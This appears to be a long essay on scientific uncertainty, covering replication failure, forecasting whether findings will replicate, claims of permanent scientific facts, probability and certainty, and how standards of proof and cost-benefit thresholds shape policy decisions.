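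There is good evidence that significant results are more likely to be reported. Tyner and colleagues examined every outcome in 200 papers and estimated that 90% of the 3,066 claims were statistically significant. If studies typically have low statistical power, a rate that high is possible only if many nonsignificant results go unreported.

Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimate how often a finding would replicate if tested again on a new sample of the same size. For a finding with a p-value of exactly 0.05, they put the chance at 25% in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% in a set of social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. Even if the original estimate were exactly right, the chance would be only 50%, because the repeat would be as likely to fall short of significance as to reach it, and most such estimates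 are too high, which lowers the chance further. To have an 80% chance of replicating, a finding in experimental economics needs a p-value below 0.00006, and only 3 of the 18 findings in their sample met that threshold.

Vu and Faridani attribute these figures to low statistical power rather than selective publication. If journals choose what to publish by p-value, they change how many findings with a p-value of 0.05 get published, but not how large the true effects behind those findings are. This argument is correct, but selective publication still misleads readers about how many studies failed.

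Effects can also differ between settings. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the country where the participants live. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about, which may be unclear from the paper. Differences in setting can be a convenient excuse for a failed replication, but an effect that appears only in one place and year is less useful than the paper probably suggested.

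### What a single failure shows

A failed replication is evidence against the original finding, but often weak evidence. Vu and Faridani define an effect as practically zero if a replication of the same size as the original study would have less than a 5% chance of detecting it. They calculate that in experimental economics, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has a 16% chance of reflecting an effect this small. That chance rises to only 21% if a same-size replication fails, and drops to 2% if it succeeds.

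The replication has at least a 95% chance of failing if the effect is practically zero, and about a 71% chance if the effect is larger. By Bayes' rule, a failure therefore multiplies the odds that the effect is practically zero by only about 1.4. A success is much more informative because it has at most a 5% chance of happening when the effect is practically zero.

Larger replications like SCORE's provide stronger evidence but can still miss small effects. With a sample of 545, a real correlation of 0.10 would be statistically significant only about 65% of the time, so some of the papers that failed to replicate in SCORE probably described real effects that were much smaller than reported.

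A successful replication does not prove that the original paper interpreted its result correctly. Suppose a study finds that people who own more books live longer. Researchers could replicate this finding in ten countries even if books have no effect on health, because richer people everywhere tend to own more books and live longer.

### Whether people can tell which findings will replicate

If experts could predict replications well, readers could have a probability for each finding without waiting for someone to repeat the study. Researchers can collect such predictions through a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a finding replicates, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the probability that it will. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, combined four earlier projects and found that such markets had correctly predicted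 the outcomes of 73% of 103 replications.

SCORE tested this on a much larger scale, with forecasts for 3,000 papers. One team, Replication Markets, used surveys and prediction markets. Another, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compares the forecasts with the results of 37 replications. Taking the median across several ways of scoring, Replication Markets was right 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%. The Center for Open Science gives 76% and 78%, but it uses each team's best-performing measure, and picking the best of several scores exaggerates success just as publishing only the best trials does. The New York Times reports that experts were right about three quarters of the time over 132 replications.

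Mody and colleagues also report that, given one finding that replicated and one that did not, each team had about a 76% chance of having rated the replicated one higher. This is closer to a measure of resolution than of calibration, so the forecasters could still have been far too optimistic.

There is some evidence that people who forecast replication results are too optimistic. In Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, traders expected 70% of a set of classic psychology experiments to replicate, and survey respondents expected 65%. In fact, 16 of 28 (57%) did. With so few studies, the gap could be due to chance. Vu and Faridani found the same tendency in market forecasts for 70 replications from earlier projects, but that evidence was also fairly weak.

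They then compared the markets with a formula that used little more than the original p-values. The formula's Brier score was 0.216 and the markets' was 0.220, so knowing the subject and being able to read the papers gave the experts no overall advantage. Neither score is much better than the 0.25 that Carla got by always forecasting 50%.

Machines did worse in SCORE. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer et al., 2026) tested three AI systems, and none could separate the claims that replicated from those that did not. SCORE began in 2019, so this result is a poor guide to what current AI models could do. However, even a better system might not predict replication well from a single paper, because the p-value may already contain much of the paper's information about whether its claims will replicate. The Center for Open Science adds that SCORE's measures of credibility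 were only weakly related to one another, so a paper that passes one check may well fail another.

### One paper and a field's conclusion

Whether SCORE's 49% success rate is alarming depends on what a paper is for. The psychologist Clintin Davis-Stober and colleagues contrast two views of the scientific literature, as a "Book of Truths" and as a "Book of Conversations". About half of the papers SCORE tested look like mistakes if journals are supposed to print truths, but if papers are contributions to a conversation, other researchers should expect to challenge them, and many will turn out to be wrong.

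Philosophers have proposed norms of assertion, such as that people should assert only what is true, what they believe, or what they can justify. Dang and Bright (2021) argue in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* that the main conclusions of scientific papers need not meet any of these norms. Their historical example is the physicist William H. Bragg, whose work in the early twentieth century they describe as successful science that broke such norms. They also argue that science needs this freedom to succeed in the long run.

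A field may learn faster if researchers can publish conclusions they don't believe. Suppose every research group in a field thinks a new theory has a 20% chance of being right. If they may publish only conclusions they believe, nobody will publish the case for the theory, and in the one case in five where it is right, the field may take much longer to find out. A bold conclusion does little harm among specialists who know how to treat it. The data must still be real, because otherwise colleagues can't argue usefully about how to interpret them.

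The argument is much weaker once a paper reaches people outside the field. Dang and Bright apply different standards to what scientists tell the public, but universities issue press releases about single papers, and journalists report the papers' conclusions as findings. In the magazine Nautilus, Dang and Bright mention that scientists debating pandemic policy could draw on hundreds of studies, some finding that masks are effective and others that masks alone are not enough. An official who reads only one of those studies could conclude either.

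Authors could easily fix part of this by saying how likely they think their conclusion is. A paper that argues for a theory but gives it a 20% chance of being true would still contribute to the debate, and a journalist could not honestly report it as a discovery. Tyner and colleagues come close to this when they write that the problem "is not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence". They point out that nobody knows the ideal replication rate, since researchers exploring unlikely ideas should expect many failures.

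A field takes longer to reach a conclusion than a single study does. In 1953 the geochemist Clair Patterson announced that the Earth was 4.5 billion years old, over a billion years older than earlier estimates. He later recalled that some of the world's best critics had tried to destroy his number, and it survived. Archaeologists discovered the Monte Verde camp in Chile in 1976 and dated it to about 14,500 years ago. Nearly 50 years later, an independent team put it at between 4,200 and 8,200 years old, which the original researchers dispute. Someone reading each paper when it came out would have found Patterson's no more certain than the Monte Verde one.

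Officials sometimes have to act on a single study, which is still better than nothing. But if it is a typical positive result of the kind SCORE tested, they should plan for an effect less than half the published size and expect only about an even chance that a larger study would find a significant effect in the same direction.

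## Whether some scientific conclusions are certain

Even odds may be fair for a typical single study, but they are far too low for the conclusion that blood circulates. The English physician William Harvey published the case for it in 1628. He calculated that the heart pumps out more blood in half an hour than the whole body contains, so the same blood must keep coming back. He could not see how it got from the arteries to the veins, but in 1661 Marcello Malpighi used a microscope to find the connecting capillaries in a frog's lungs. "Best guess" seems to understate how certain this conclusion is, because nobody can describe a realistic discovery that would make doctors give it up.

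Scientists took longer to agree about atoms, which some leading physicists and chemists still doubted in 1900. Over the next decade or so, Jean Perrin compared about a dozen ways of working out how many molecules a given amount of a substance contains, from the jiggling of tiny grains in water to radioactive decay. The answers roughly agreed, and microscopes can now pick out single atoms. But John Dalton, who brought atoms into modern chemistry, wrongly thought nobody could ever split one. Scientists have dropped much of what they once believed about atoms, but the claim that matter consists of them is about as safe as any in science, partly because it says less than the claims they dropped.

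### Vickers's case for permanent facts

The philosopher Peter Vickers argues that scientists have already established many facts for good. He calls a claim "future-proof" if science has reached the truth and no feasible discovery would lead scientists to reject it. His examples include that the Sun is a star, that smoking causes cancer, and that South America split from Africa between 120 and 160 million years ago. Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, the opening chapter of his book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, proposes to recognise such claims by two features of the scientific community:

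- At least 95% of the relevant scientists would call the claim a scientific fact, without hedging.
- The community is large and international, and includes a substantial diversity of perspectives.

Neither condition is about the evidence itself. Vickers thinks that even specialists can examine only a fraction of the evidence for something like evolution, so the best anyone can do is rely on the judgement of the whole community. He argues that a diverse community agrees this strongly only when the evidence is enormous.

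He argues mainly from history, saying that no claim meeting both conditions has ever been overturned. In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, he adds cases in which scientists agreed on a claim before they had the instruments to check it. Geologists accepted continental drift before anyone could measure the continents moving, and chemists agreed that the benzene molecule was hexagonal before microscopes could show it.

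Some past cases are awkward for Vickers's conditions. Many geologists once believed that the continents had never moved, and physicists in 1900 were very confident in classical physics. Vickers replies that geologists never agreed strongly enough about fixed continents and that their community was not diverse enough. He says the physics community also lacked diversity, because roughly 99% of its members were men. Glenn Branch (2024), reviewing *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, finds this unsatisfying because Vickers never defines diversity of perspectives or shows that a mostly male community must lack it. Vickers offers the conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so he can set them as high as he likes, but higher conditions cover fewer claims.

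A strict diversity condition also weakens the historical argument. If hardly any scientific community was diverse enough before the middle of the twentieth century, few qualifying claims have had more than some decades in which to be overturned. A historian deciding whether 95% of scientists would have called a claim a fact in 1900 has no survey to consult, and already knows whether the claim held up. Even if 1% of qualifying claims were false, there would still be about a 5% chance of a perfect record across 300 independent claims (0.99^300). The record is a good reason for high confidence, but it doesn't show that qualifying claims will never be overturned.

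### Asking scientists whether they agree

Vickers also wanted a way to measure agreement today. Coda Story, an online magazine, reports that an early trial on the colour of grass mostly led to philosophical argument about whether colour is an objective property. In June 2023 he and his colleagues tried a statement they expected to be uncontroversial, that science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19.

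In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries, and 6,807 replied. Of these, 93.2% agreed, below the 95% in Vickers's book. Agreement had been 95.2% after the first 4,505 replies, so only about 89% of the later respondents agreed. Lack of expertise does not seem to explain the shortfall, since 93.5% of physicists agreed.

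Some scientists may have objected to the wording. Vickers and colleagues suggest that people influenced by Popper might deny that anything in science is beyond reasonable doubt. One participant said the virus triggers the disease, but lifestyle and other illnesses also help cause it. At Argentina's national research council, only 78% of respondents agreed. When the researchers followed up with a Spanish statement that scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus causes the disease, 142 of 143 respondents agreed. Only a quarter of those invited replied, but the change of more than 20 points is much larger than the gap between 93% and 95%.

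Vickers and colleagues therefore suggest dropping the fixed threshold and using the COVID-19 result as a baseline. If another claim gets about 93% agreement in the same kind of survey, scientists agree on it about as strongly as they agree that a virus causes COVID-19. This approach is more realistic, but it requires treating one claim as settled before the survey begins, so the survey can no longer show independently which claims are settled. More than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part in the 2024–27 phase of the survey network, now called C-SCOPE.

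### Discarded theories and unconceived ones

In 1981 the American philosopher Larry Laudan listed a dozen once-successful theories whose central claims scientists now reject. They included the theories of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, and caloric, a fluid that supposedly carried heat. Pierre-Simon Laplace had used caloric theory to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound, which was too low. Laudan concluded that a theory's success is poor evidence that it is even approximately true.

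This is the best-known version of the pessimistic argument from past failures, but a list of failures does not give a failure rate. Laudan suggested that for every successful past theory that still seems to describe real things, one could find half a dozen once-successful theories that do not, but he did not count them. Picking out only the failures makes science look less reliable than it is, just as publishing only the successful trials of a drug makes the drug look more effective than it is.

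Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they have thought of. Kyle Stanford, another American philosopher, argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly missed serious alternatives that later scientists came to accept. For example, Newton's followers did not consider general relativity because nobody had thought of it yet.

It is hard to say whether a scientific conclusion is certain because nobody can calculate how well theories not yet conceived would fit the evidence. Suppose researchers give three known theories a 30% chance each and leave 10% for unconceived theories, and an experiment then rules out two of the three. The surviving theory's probability is 75% (30/40) if the unconceived theories would have predicted the result just as well, and 100% if none of them could have predicted it. Further experiments do not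 help if an unconceived theory makes the same predictions as the survivor.

Vickers replies in *The Historical Challenge to Future-Proof Science* that many of these arguments concern things nobody can observe, whereas most of his examples concern things people can observe, broadly speaking. That seems right for the circulation of the blood. Someone might yet think of a new explanation of why the heart beats, but it would still have to include the capillaries that Malpighi saw. The arguments have more force against theories about what the world is ultimately made of. Atoms are in between, since people see them only with instruments that take physics to interpret.

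### What later theories keep

One common reply to Laudan is that scientists rarely throw away a whole theory. In the 1820s Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out how much light a glass surface reflects, assuming that light is a vibration in an invisible medium called the ether. Physicists no longer believe in the ether, but Fresnel's formulas follow from modern electromagnetic theory and opticians still use them. Philosophers who call themselves selective realists believe only the parts of a theory that were needed for its successful predictions.

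Those parts are hard to identify in advance. According to *Second level evidence for future-proof science*, researchers often can't tell that an assumption was unnecessary until later work shows it to be false. A physicist in 1850 would probably have called the ether indispensable, because light waves seemed to need something to travel in. A theory's success can therefore show that part of it is true without showing which part.

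Another reply is that scientists now have far more evidence. In 2011 the philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach estimated that at least 80% of all scientific work had taken place since 1950, and argued that the most successful theories had been stable throughout that time. Most of Laudan's examples are from the nineteenth century or earlier. But physicists in 1900 could also have pointed to a century of rapidly growing evidence, and papers that take a theory for granted add to the volume of scientific work without trying to replace the theory. The reply is strongest where the new evidence comes from many independent methods, as Perrin's evidence for molecules did.

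Even when a theory is wrong, it matters how wrong. Asimov (1989), in *The Relativity of Wrong*, answers a student who had written to him that people in every century thought they understood the universe and were always mistaken. His main example is the shape of the Earth, using the amount by which the surface curves away from a flat line over one mile:

| Theory | Curvature per mile | Size of the correction |
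|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 inches | |
| Sphere | 8 inches | 8 inches |
| Sphere flattened at the poles | 7.973 to 8.027 inches | up to 0.027 inches |
| Slightly pear-shaped | almost the same | millionths of an inch |

The correction to the Earth's shape from a sphere to a flattened sphere was about 300 times smaller than the correction from flat to spherical. The Earth's longest diameter is 12,755 km and its shortest is 12,711 km, so calling it a sphere is off by about a third of 1%. The satellite Vanguard I, launched in 1958, revealed that the Earth is also slightly pear-shaped, a correction thousands of times smaller than the one for flattening. Asimov saw no reason to think that scientists would next find the Earth to be a radically different shape, such as a cube.

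Whether an error is small depends on what people want to do. A builder can ignore the Earth's curve because the surface drops only 8 inches in the first mile, but a navigator has to account for it because the drop grows with the square of the distance and reaches about 1.3 miles after 100 miles.

Asimov's example is also favourable because the Earth has a shape that people can measure more and more accurately. The flat-Earth theory was nearly right about curvature but completely wrong about whether the Earth has an edge. Similarly, caloric theory gave some good numbers, but caloric does not exist, and refining the theory could not have changed that. Estimates of measurable quantities tend to survive a change of theory much better than accounts of what underlies them.

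### Why no amount of evidence reaches 100%

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Infinite Certainty* (2008) that nobody should be 100% confident even that 2 + 2 = 4. He thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 is always and exactly true, but he could in principle have hallucinated or misremembered all his reasons for believing it. Similarly, it may be true that nothing ever exceeds the speed of light, even though no physicist can be absolutely sure.

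Yudkowsky argues that someone who is 99.99% confident claims to be able to make 10,000 independent statements of equal strength with about one error. At 99.9999%, the claim covers a million statements, which would take about a year to make at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. He doubts that people could reach even 99.99% for statements like "53 is a prime number".

That example seems too pessimistic. Anyone can check that 53 is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, since any composite number below 64 has a prime factor below 8. But people who skip the check make mistakes, and 51 looks just as prime but equals 3 × 17. How reliable such statements are depends on which statements count as similar, which is the reference-class problem again.

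In a companion essay Yudkowsky argues that 0 and 1 are not probabilities at all, using a scale called log odds. To get a credence in decibels, take the base-10 logarithm of the odds and multiply by 10:

| Credence | Odds | Decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1:1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9:1 | 9.5 |
| 99% | 99:1 | 20 |
| 99.99% | 9,999:1 | 40 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999:1 | 60 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

On this scale, people can add up evidence instead of multiplying it. The positive blood pressure trial, with its likelihood ratio of 16, adds 12 decibels whatever probability a person starts from. A researcher who starts at 10%, or −9.5 decibels, reaches 2.5 decibels after one positive trial and 14.5 after two, the same 64% and 97% as before. Six positive trials would take her past 60 decibels. Since 100% is infinitely far up the scale and 0% is infinitely far down, Yudkowsky concludes that 0 and 1 are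 not probabilities, just as infinity is not a whole number.

In practice, the possibility of a shared flaw usually limits researchers much sooner. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that would make every trial positive even if the drug did nothing. Then the trials' combined likelihood ratio can never exceed 1,000, or 30 decibels. The researcher who started at 10% can never get past about 99.1%, however many trials she adds. To go higher, she needs a method that would not share the flaw.

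Mathematicians have a good reason to keep 0 and 1 as probabilities. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, and Yudkowsky admits that without this, theorists would have to re-prove many standard results. "It will rain tomorrow or it will not" also seems to have a probability of exactly 1. His argument is better as advice about claims that evidence could bear on, where it agrees with Cromwell's rule.

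Uncertain claims can differ greatly in probability. In another essay from January 2008, Yudkowsky called the mistake of treating them all alike the fallacy of gray. Nothing is perfectly black or white, but some greys are much lighter than others. The claims that the Sun consists mostly of hydrogen and helium and that the Moon consists of green cheese are both uncertain in the strict sense, but the first is high above zero on the decibel scale and the second is far below it.

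### Practical certainty

A conclusion is absolutely certain if its probability is exactly 1, and practically certain if the chance of error is too small to affect what a sensible person does. People can feel no doubt about a practically certain conclusion even if its probability is below 1. For example, a surgeon can operate without worrying about whether blood circulates and still agree that the probability of this is slightly below 1.

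Much of the argument over Vickers's future-proof facts goes away once practical certainty is separated from absolute certainty. Branch describes these facts as certain if one sets aside "hyperbolic skepticism", such as the idea that all of life is a dream. Vickers and colleagues set their survey's standard of proof above good reason to believe but below certainty. Vickers told Jana Bacevic in an interview that nearly all philosophers of science, including those who doubt that theories are true, are certain of some scientific facts. If these philosophers mean practical certainty, a fallibilist can accept all three positions. The remaining disagreement is over how many claims qualify, and whether the deeper theories do.

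Whether a conclusion is practically certain depends on its use as well as its chance of error. If the blood-group labels on donated blood were right 99.9% of the time (an invented figure), a label would be practically certain for estimating how much of each type a hospital has in stock. It would not be certain enough for a transfusion, where a mistake can kill and a second test costs little.

People can also be practically certain that something happens without knowing why. Oxford University Press's *Scientific facts are not 100% certain. So what?* notes that in 2020 scientists still couldn't fully explain why ice is slippery, but everyone knew that it was and that sand or salt would help. The essay explains the difference by separating basic science, which seeks complete explanations, from applied science, which needs only workable answers. Separating what happens from why it happens is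 probably more useful, since the essay's distinction can't explain why "the Sun is a star", a claim of basic science, is practically certain.

### When the IPCC leaves out the qualifier

Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote in the IPCC's 2010 guidance that it may be appropriate to state a conclusion as fact, without a qualifier such as "virtually certain", when both evidence and understanding are "overwhelming". They gave no percentage for this. "Virtually certain" already covers 99% to 100%, so a statement of fact has no probability range of its own, and report writers have to judge when a qualifier would no longer tell readers anything useful.

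In 2021 the IPCC wrote that it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Its earlier reports used likelihood terms for a related claim. In 2001 it said that greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the warming over the previous 50 years. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007, and in 2013 it said it was "extremely likely" that human influence was the dominant cause of the warming since the mid-twentieth century.

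The evidence had improved, but the 2021 sentence is also a weaker claim, because it leaves out how much people have warmed the planet. The same report returned to calibrated language for the amount. Its best estimate was 1.07 °C of human-caused warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C.

If the errors in that estimate followed a bell curve with 66% of the probability inside the range, zero warming would be about four standard errors away, and the chance that people had caused none would be roughly 1 in 40,000. Bailey found that errors of that size are much more common than a bell curve predicts, so the calculation alone would not justify leaving out the qualifier. But climate scientists have evidence that does not depend on this calculation. Laboratory physicists have measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower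 atmosphere has warmed, as expected if greenhouse gases are responsible, whereas a brighter Sun would have warmed both.

The authors could describe how the "virtually certain" finding about land and ocean warming that Germany's delegate questioned might realistically fail, at least for a while. Nobody has a comparable account of how all the evidence of human-caused warming could be wrong at once.

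## Why policy decisions create a demand for certainty

Few of the conclusions that officials rely on are as secure as the finding that people have warmed the planet. A food regulator might learn that there is a 3% chance that a new additive damages the liver, but it must still either allow shops to sell the additive or not, just as a town must either evacuate or stay put.

Officials often ask their advisers for a yes or a no. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains how the European Food Safety Authority handles uncertainty, addresses experts' objection that decision-makers want to hear "safe" or "not safe" instead of a probability. It replies that "safe" already implies some acceptable level of certainty. Once somebody has made the difficult decision about what that level should be, the experts can say "safe" without qualification.

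### How probable harm must be before it pays to act

Suppose a river may flood a town this winter. Temporary barriers would cost £1 million and would prevent £20 million of damage if the river floods (the figures are invented). If the probability of a flood is *p*, a town without barriers should expect to lose *p* × £20 million that it could have saved. A town with barriers spends £1 million whatever happens. The barriers are worth the money if *p* × 20 is greater than 1, so the rule is:

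*act if probability of harm > cost of acting / loss avoided*

Here the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If the chance of a flood is 10% every winter, putting up barriers for 100 winters costs £100 million, while never putting them up costs about £200 million. But in about 90 of those winters the barriers will turn out to be unnecessary, and residents may well conclude that the forecasters were wrong.

The loss in the formula is only the damage that acting would prevent. If a flood would do £30 million of damage and the barriers would stop two thirds of it, the loss to use is £20 million. The rule also assumes that losing £20 million is 20 times as bad as losing £1 million. If losing £20 million would bankrupt a town, the town should act at a lower probability than the rule gives. When lives are at risk, someone also has to decide how much expense and disruption is justified to save one.

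Different actions have different thresholds, even for the same flood:

| Action | Cost | Loss avoided in a flood | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text residents to move their cars | £5,000 | £500,000 | 1% |
| Put up barriers | £1 million | £20 million | 5% |
| Move everyone out for a week | £6 million | £15 million | 40% |

With a 10% chance of a flood, the town should send the texts and put up the barriers, but let people stay. A forecaster who had to answer yes or no would probably say the river will not flood. She would be right nine times out of ten, but a town that relied on her answer would leave the barriers in storage.

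Decision-makers who use the rule may not need a precise probability. If experts can say only that the chance is between 10% and 30%, the decision about each action is the same across that range. If the range were 2% to 20%, the decision about the barriers would depend on where the chance fell within it, and a better forecast might be worth paying for.

Governments have sometimes accepted in principle that they should act before they are certain. A note in *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty* (Traynor, 2015), a lawyer's account of the subject, quotes the United Nations climate convention, which says that a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone measures. But the convention does not say how much certainty is enough, so its members can agree with the principle and still disagree about every measure.

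### Standards of proof in court, medicine and physics

A standard of proof is the level of evidence that people require before they accept a claim for a given purpose. Choosing one means weighing the harm of accepting a false claim, *A*, against the harm of rejecting a true one, *B*. It is better to accept the claim when its probability is above *A* / (*A* + *B*). In the flood rule, *A* is the £1 million wasted on unnecessary barriers, and *B* is the net loss of £19 million from going without necessary ones.

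In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. In an ordinary civil case, wrongly making the defendant pay is about as bad as wrongly leaving the claimant without compensation, so the threshold is 50%. Someone who is 80% likely to have caused a death could therefore lose a civil case and be acquitted in a criminal one, without either court making a mistake.

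| Decision | Usual standard | Mistake it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Civil judgment | More likely than not | Neither in particular |
| Criminal conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt, with no official percentage | Punishing an innocent person |
| Drug approval in the United States | Traditionally two convincing trials | Selling a drug that doesn't work |
| Discovery in particle physics | A result five standard errors from what is expected without a new effect | Announcing something that does not exist |

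The legal standards concern the probability that a claim is true, while the other two are mostly rules about data. If regulators require a statistically significant benefit in each of two trials, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing each one by luck and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both. As in the blood pressure example, the 1 in 1,600 figure is not the probability that an approved drug is useless.

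American regulators accept weaker evidence when waiting would do more harm. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, they created a faster route to approval for drugs against serious diseases. A company could win approval by showing that its drug affected a laboratory measure likely to predict a real benefit. Particle physicists can be stricter, because nobody dies if they wait two more years to announce a particle. They also have reason to be stricter, since very large errors are much more common than a bell curve predicts. In 2011 a team in Italy reported neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light, with a discrepancy of six standard errors, but the main cause was a badly connected cable.

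### Whether scientists can leave value judgements to others

Accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one can cause harm, and philosophers call the risk of that harm "inductive risk". Weighing the two mistakes requires a judgement about what matters, and philosophers disagree about whether scientists can avoid making it.

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments. Their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses, he said, and no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. He compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. In his view, the drug claim needs much stronger evidence because a mistake about it would be morally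 worse.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs more assurance than a vet who wants to use the vaccine on animals. A scientist who accepts that the batch is safe imposes one standard on both, whereas giving the probability lets each apply their own.

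Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97%. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a further claim about it. Jeffrey seems right about what goes on in a scientist's head. But other people will rely on a published probability, and somebody has to decide that the analysis behind it is good enough to publish.

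From 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas pressed this point by examining choices scientists make long before they report a result. One of her examples was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Suppose 12 out of 100 rats clearly have tumours and another 6 have growths that could be tumours. Counting the doubtful cases raises the risk of a false alarm, while leaving them out raises the risk of missing a real danger. An official who sees only the final estimate cannot reverse the decision about how to count them.

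Douglas thought that values could not replace evidence. A pathologist can count doubtful growths as tumours out of caution, but she should not conclude that dioxin is dangerous because she dislikes the companies that produce it.

In 2013 Gregor Betz defended a position close to Jeffrey's, arguing that scientists can avoid controversial value judgements by stating their uncertainty openly and hedging their findings. The pathologist could report that between 12% and 18% of the rats had tumours. If she is still unsure, she can widen the range until the claim is beyond reasonable doubt. The claim is then as safe to rely on as the everyday facts that nobody thinks of as moral judgements.

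This works well for one doubtful choice. If a risk estimate depends on five such choices, each of which could raise the answer by half, the top of the range will be about 7.6 times the bottom (1.5^5). The official may then learn only that the additive will harm between 1 and 8 people in 100,000, and the threshold for a ban may lie within that range. A narrower range would be more useful, but to produce one the scientist would have to decide which possibilities to leave out.

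Jeffrey and Betz give better advice for writing reports. Scientists usually don't know everyone who will use their findings, and voters didn't choose them to decide how cautious a country should be. Rudner's argument is hard to reject when scientists make the decision themselves, as when a committee must decide whether to stop a drug trial. Douglas is right that some judgements are too deeply embedded in an analysis for anyone to report them all. Scientists can still report the few that change the answer most, and officials can tell scientists beforehand which mistake they more want to avoid.

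### Exact forecasts of uncertain policies

Many analysts do the opposite of what Betz recommends. The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions and estimates that rest on weak assumptions or limited data. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, distinguishes six practices, shown here with invented examples except for the forecasts by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what proposed American laws would cost:

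| Practice | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | People generally accept a prediction as true, though it may not be | The CBO's forecasts |
| Duelling certitudes | Analysts make contradictory predictions from different assumptions, each without admitting doubt | One study finds that a tax will create 50,000 jobs, another that it will destroy 50,000 |
| Conflating science and advocacy | An analyst picks assumptions to reach a conclusion chosen in advance | A lobby group tries ten models and publishes the most helpful one |
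| Wishful extrapolation | An analyst extends a finding by assumptions that don't hold | A trial on people under 50 becomes a forecast for people over 70 |
| Illogical certitude | An analyst draws a conclusion that does not follow | A small trial finds no significant effect, so the drug has none |
| Media overreach | Journalists report an analysis too early or exaggerate it | A draft forecast becomes a headline |

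In March 2010 the CBO and a congressional tax committee predicted that President Obama's health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The $138 billion was a small difference between much larger figures. The CBO expected the expansion of insurance coverage alone to cost $938 billion, so a 15% higher cost would have erased the saving. Manski notes in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018) that the media largely reported the forecast as fact.

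Seven years later the CBO predicted that a Republican bill to undo part of the reform would cut deficits by $337 billion. This time it warned that the responses of states, employers, hospitals and others were hard to predict, and said it aimed for the middle of the possible outcomes, but it did not give the range. Manski cites a 1996 remark by the economist Alan Auerbach that some forecasts of how tax changes will affect revenue are so uncertain that an honest analyst could report half or double the figure. If that were true of this forecast, the range would run from about $170 billion to $670 billion.

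Manski suggests that the CBO publish a low and a high figure with each forecast. For example, it could choose them so that it thinks the result has a 10% chance of falling below the low figure and a 10% chance of exceeding the high one. Congress could still use the middle figure in its accounts.

Analysts have practical reasons for leaving out the range. A former CBO director told Manski in 2010 that he expected Congress to be very displeased if the office admitted uncertainty in its official forecasts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern observed in 1963 that government statisticians defended their figures too strongly because Congress had threatened their funding when it suspected errors. Consultants say clients want a single number. Manski adds that journals reward strong, new findings and the public is impatient for clear recommendations.

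Manski then asks whether hiding uncertainty could be good for society, and considers three arguments that it could. One is that people can't cope with uncertainty. He answers that psychologists recognise severe intolerance of uncertainty as part of an anxiety disorder that only about 3% to 7% of people ever have. This is a weak test of the argument, because plenty of people without the disorder may still dislike uncertain answers, but it does suggest that very few are incapable of dealing with them.

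Treating the best guess as certain simplifies decisions, which is another argument for doing it, but it can also make them worse. A town that treats a 10% chance of flooding as "no flood" leaves its flood barriers in storage. Manski points out that people who assume they know the answer also have no reason to pay for more research or diversify their investments.

One argument for presenting figures as certain is that people need an agreed number to coordinate their decisions. To divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states, officials need one population figure for each state, even though every census contains errors. Accountants need single figures for the same reason, but under their own standards they should also describe an estimate as an estimate and explain its limits. The need for an agreed number therefore does not justify hiding the uncertainty.

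Analysts who cannot give any probability can still help. Manski describes two rules from decision theory for such cases. Maximin means choosing the action with the least bad worst outcome. Minimax regret means choosing the action whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Both rules favour the £1 million barriers. If the barriers cost £12 million, maximin would still favour them, since spending £12 million is better than losing £20 million. Minimax regret would not, because wasting £12 million would be a bigger mistake than failing to save a net £8 million. Choosing between these rules is another value judgement that an exact forecast can hide.

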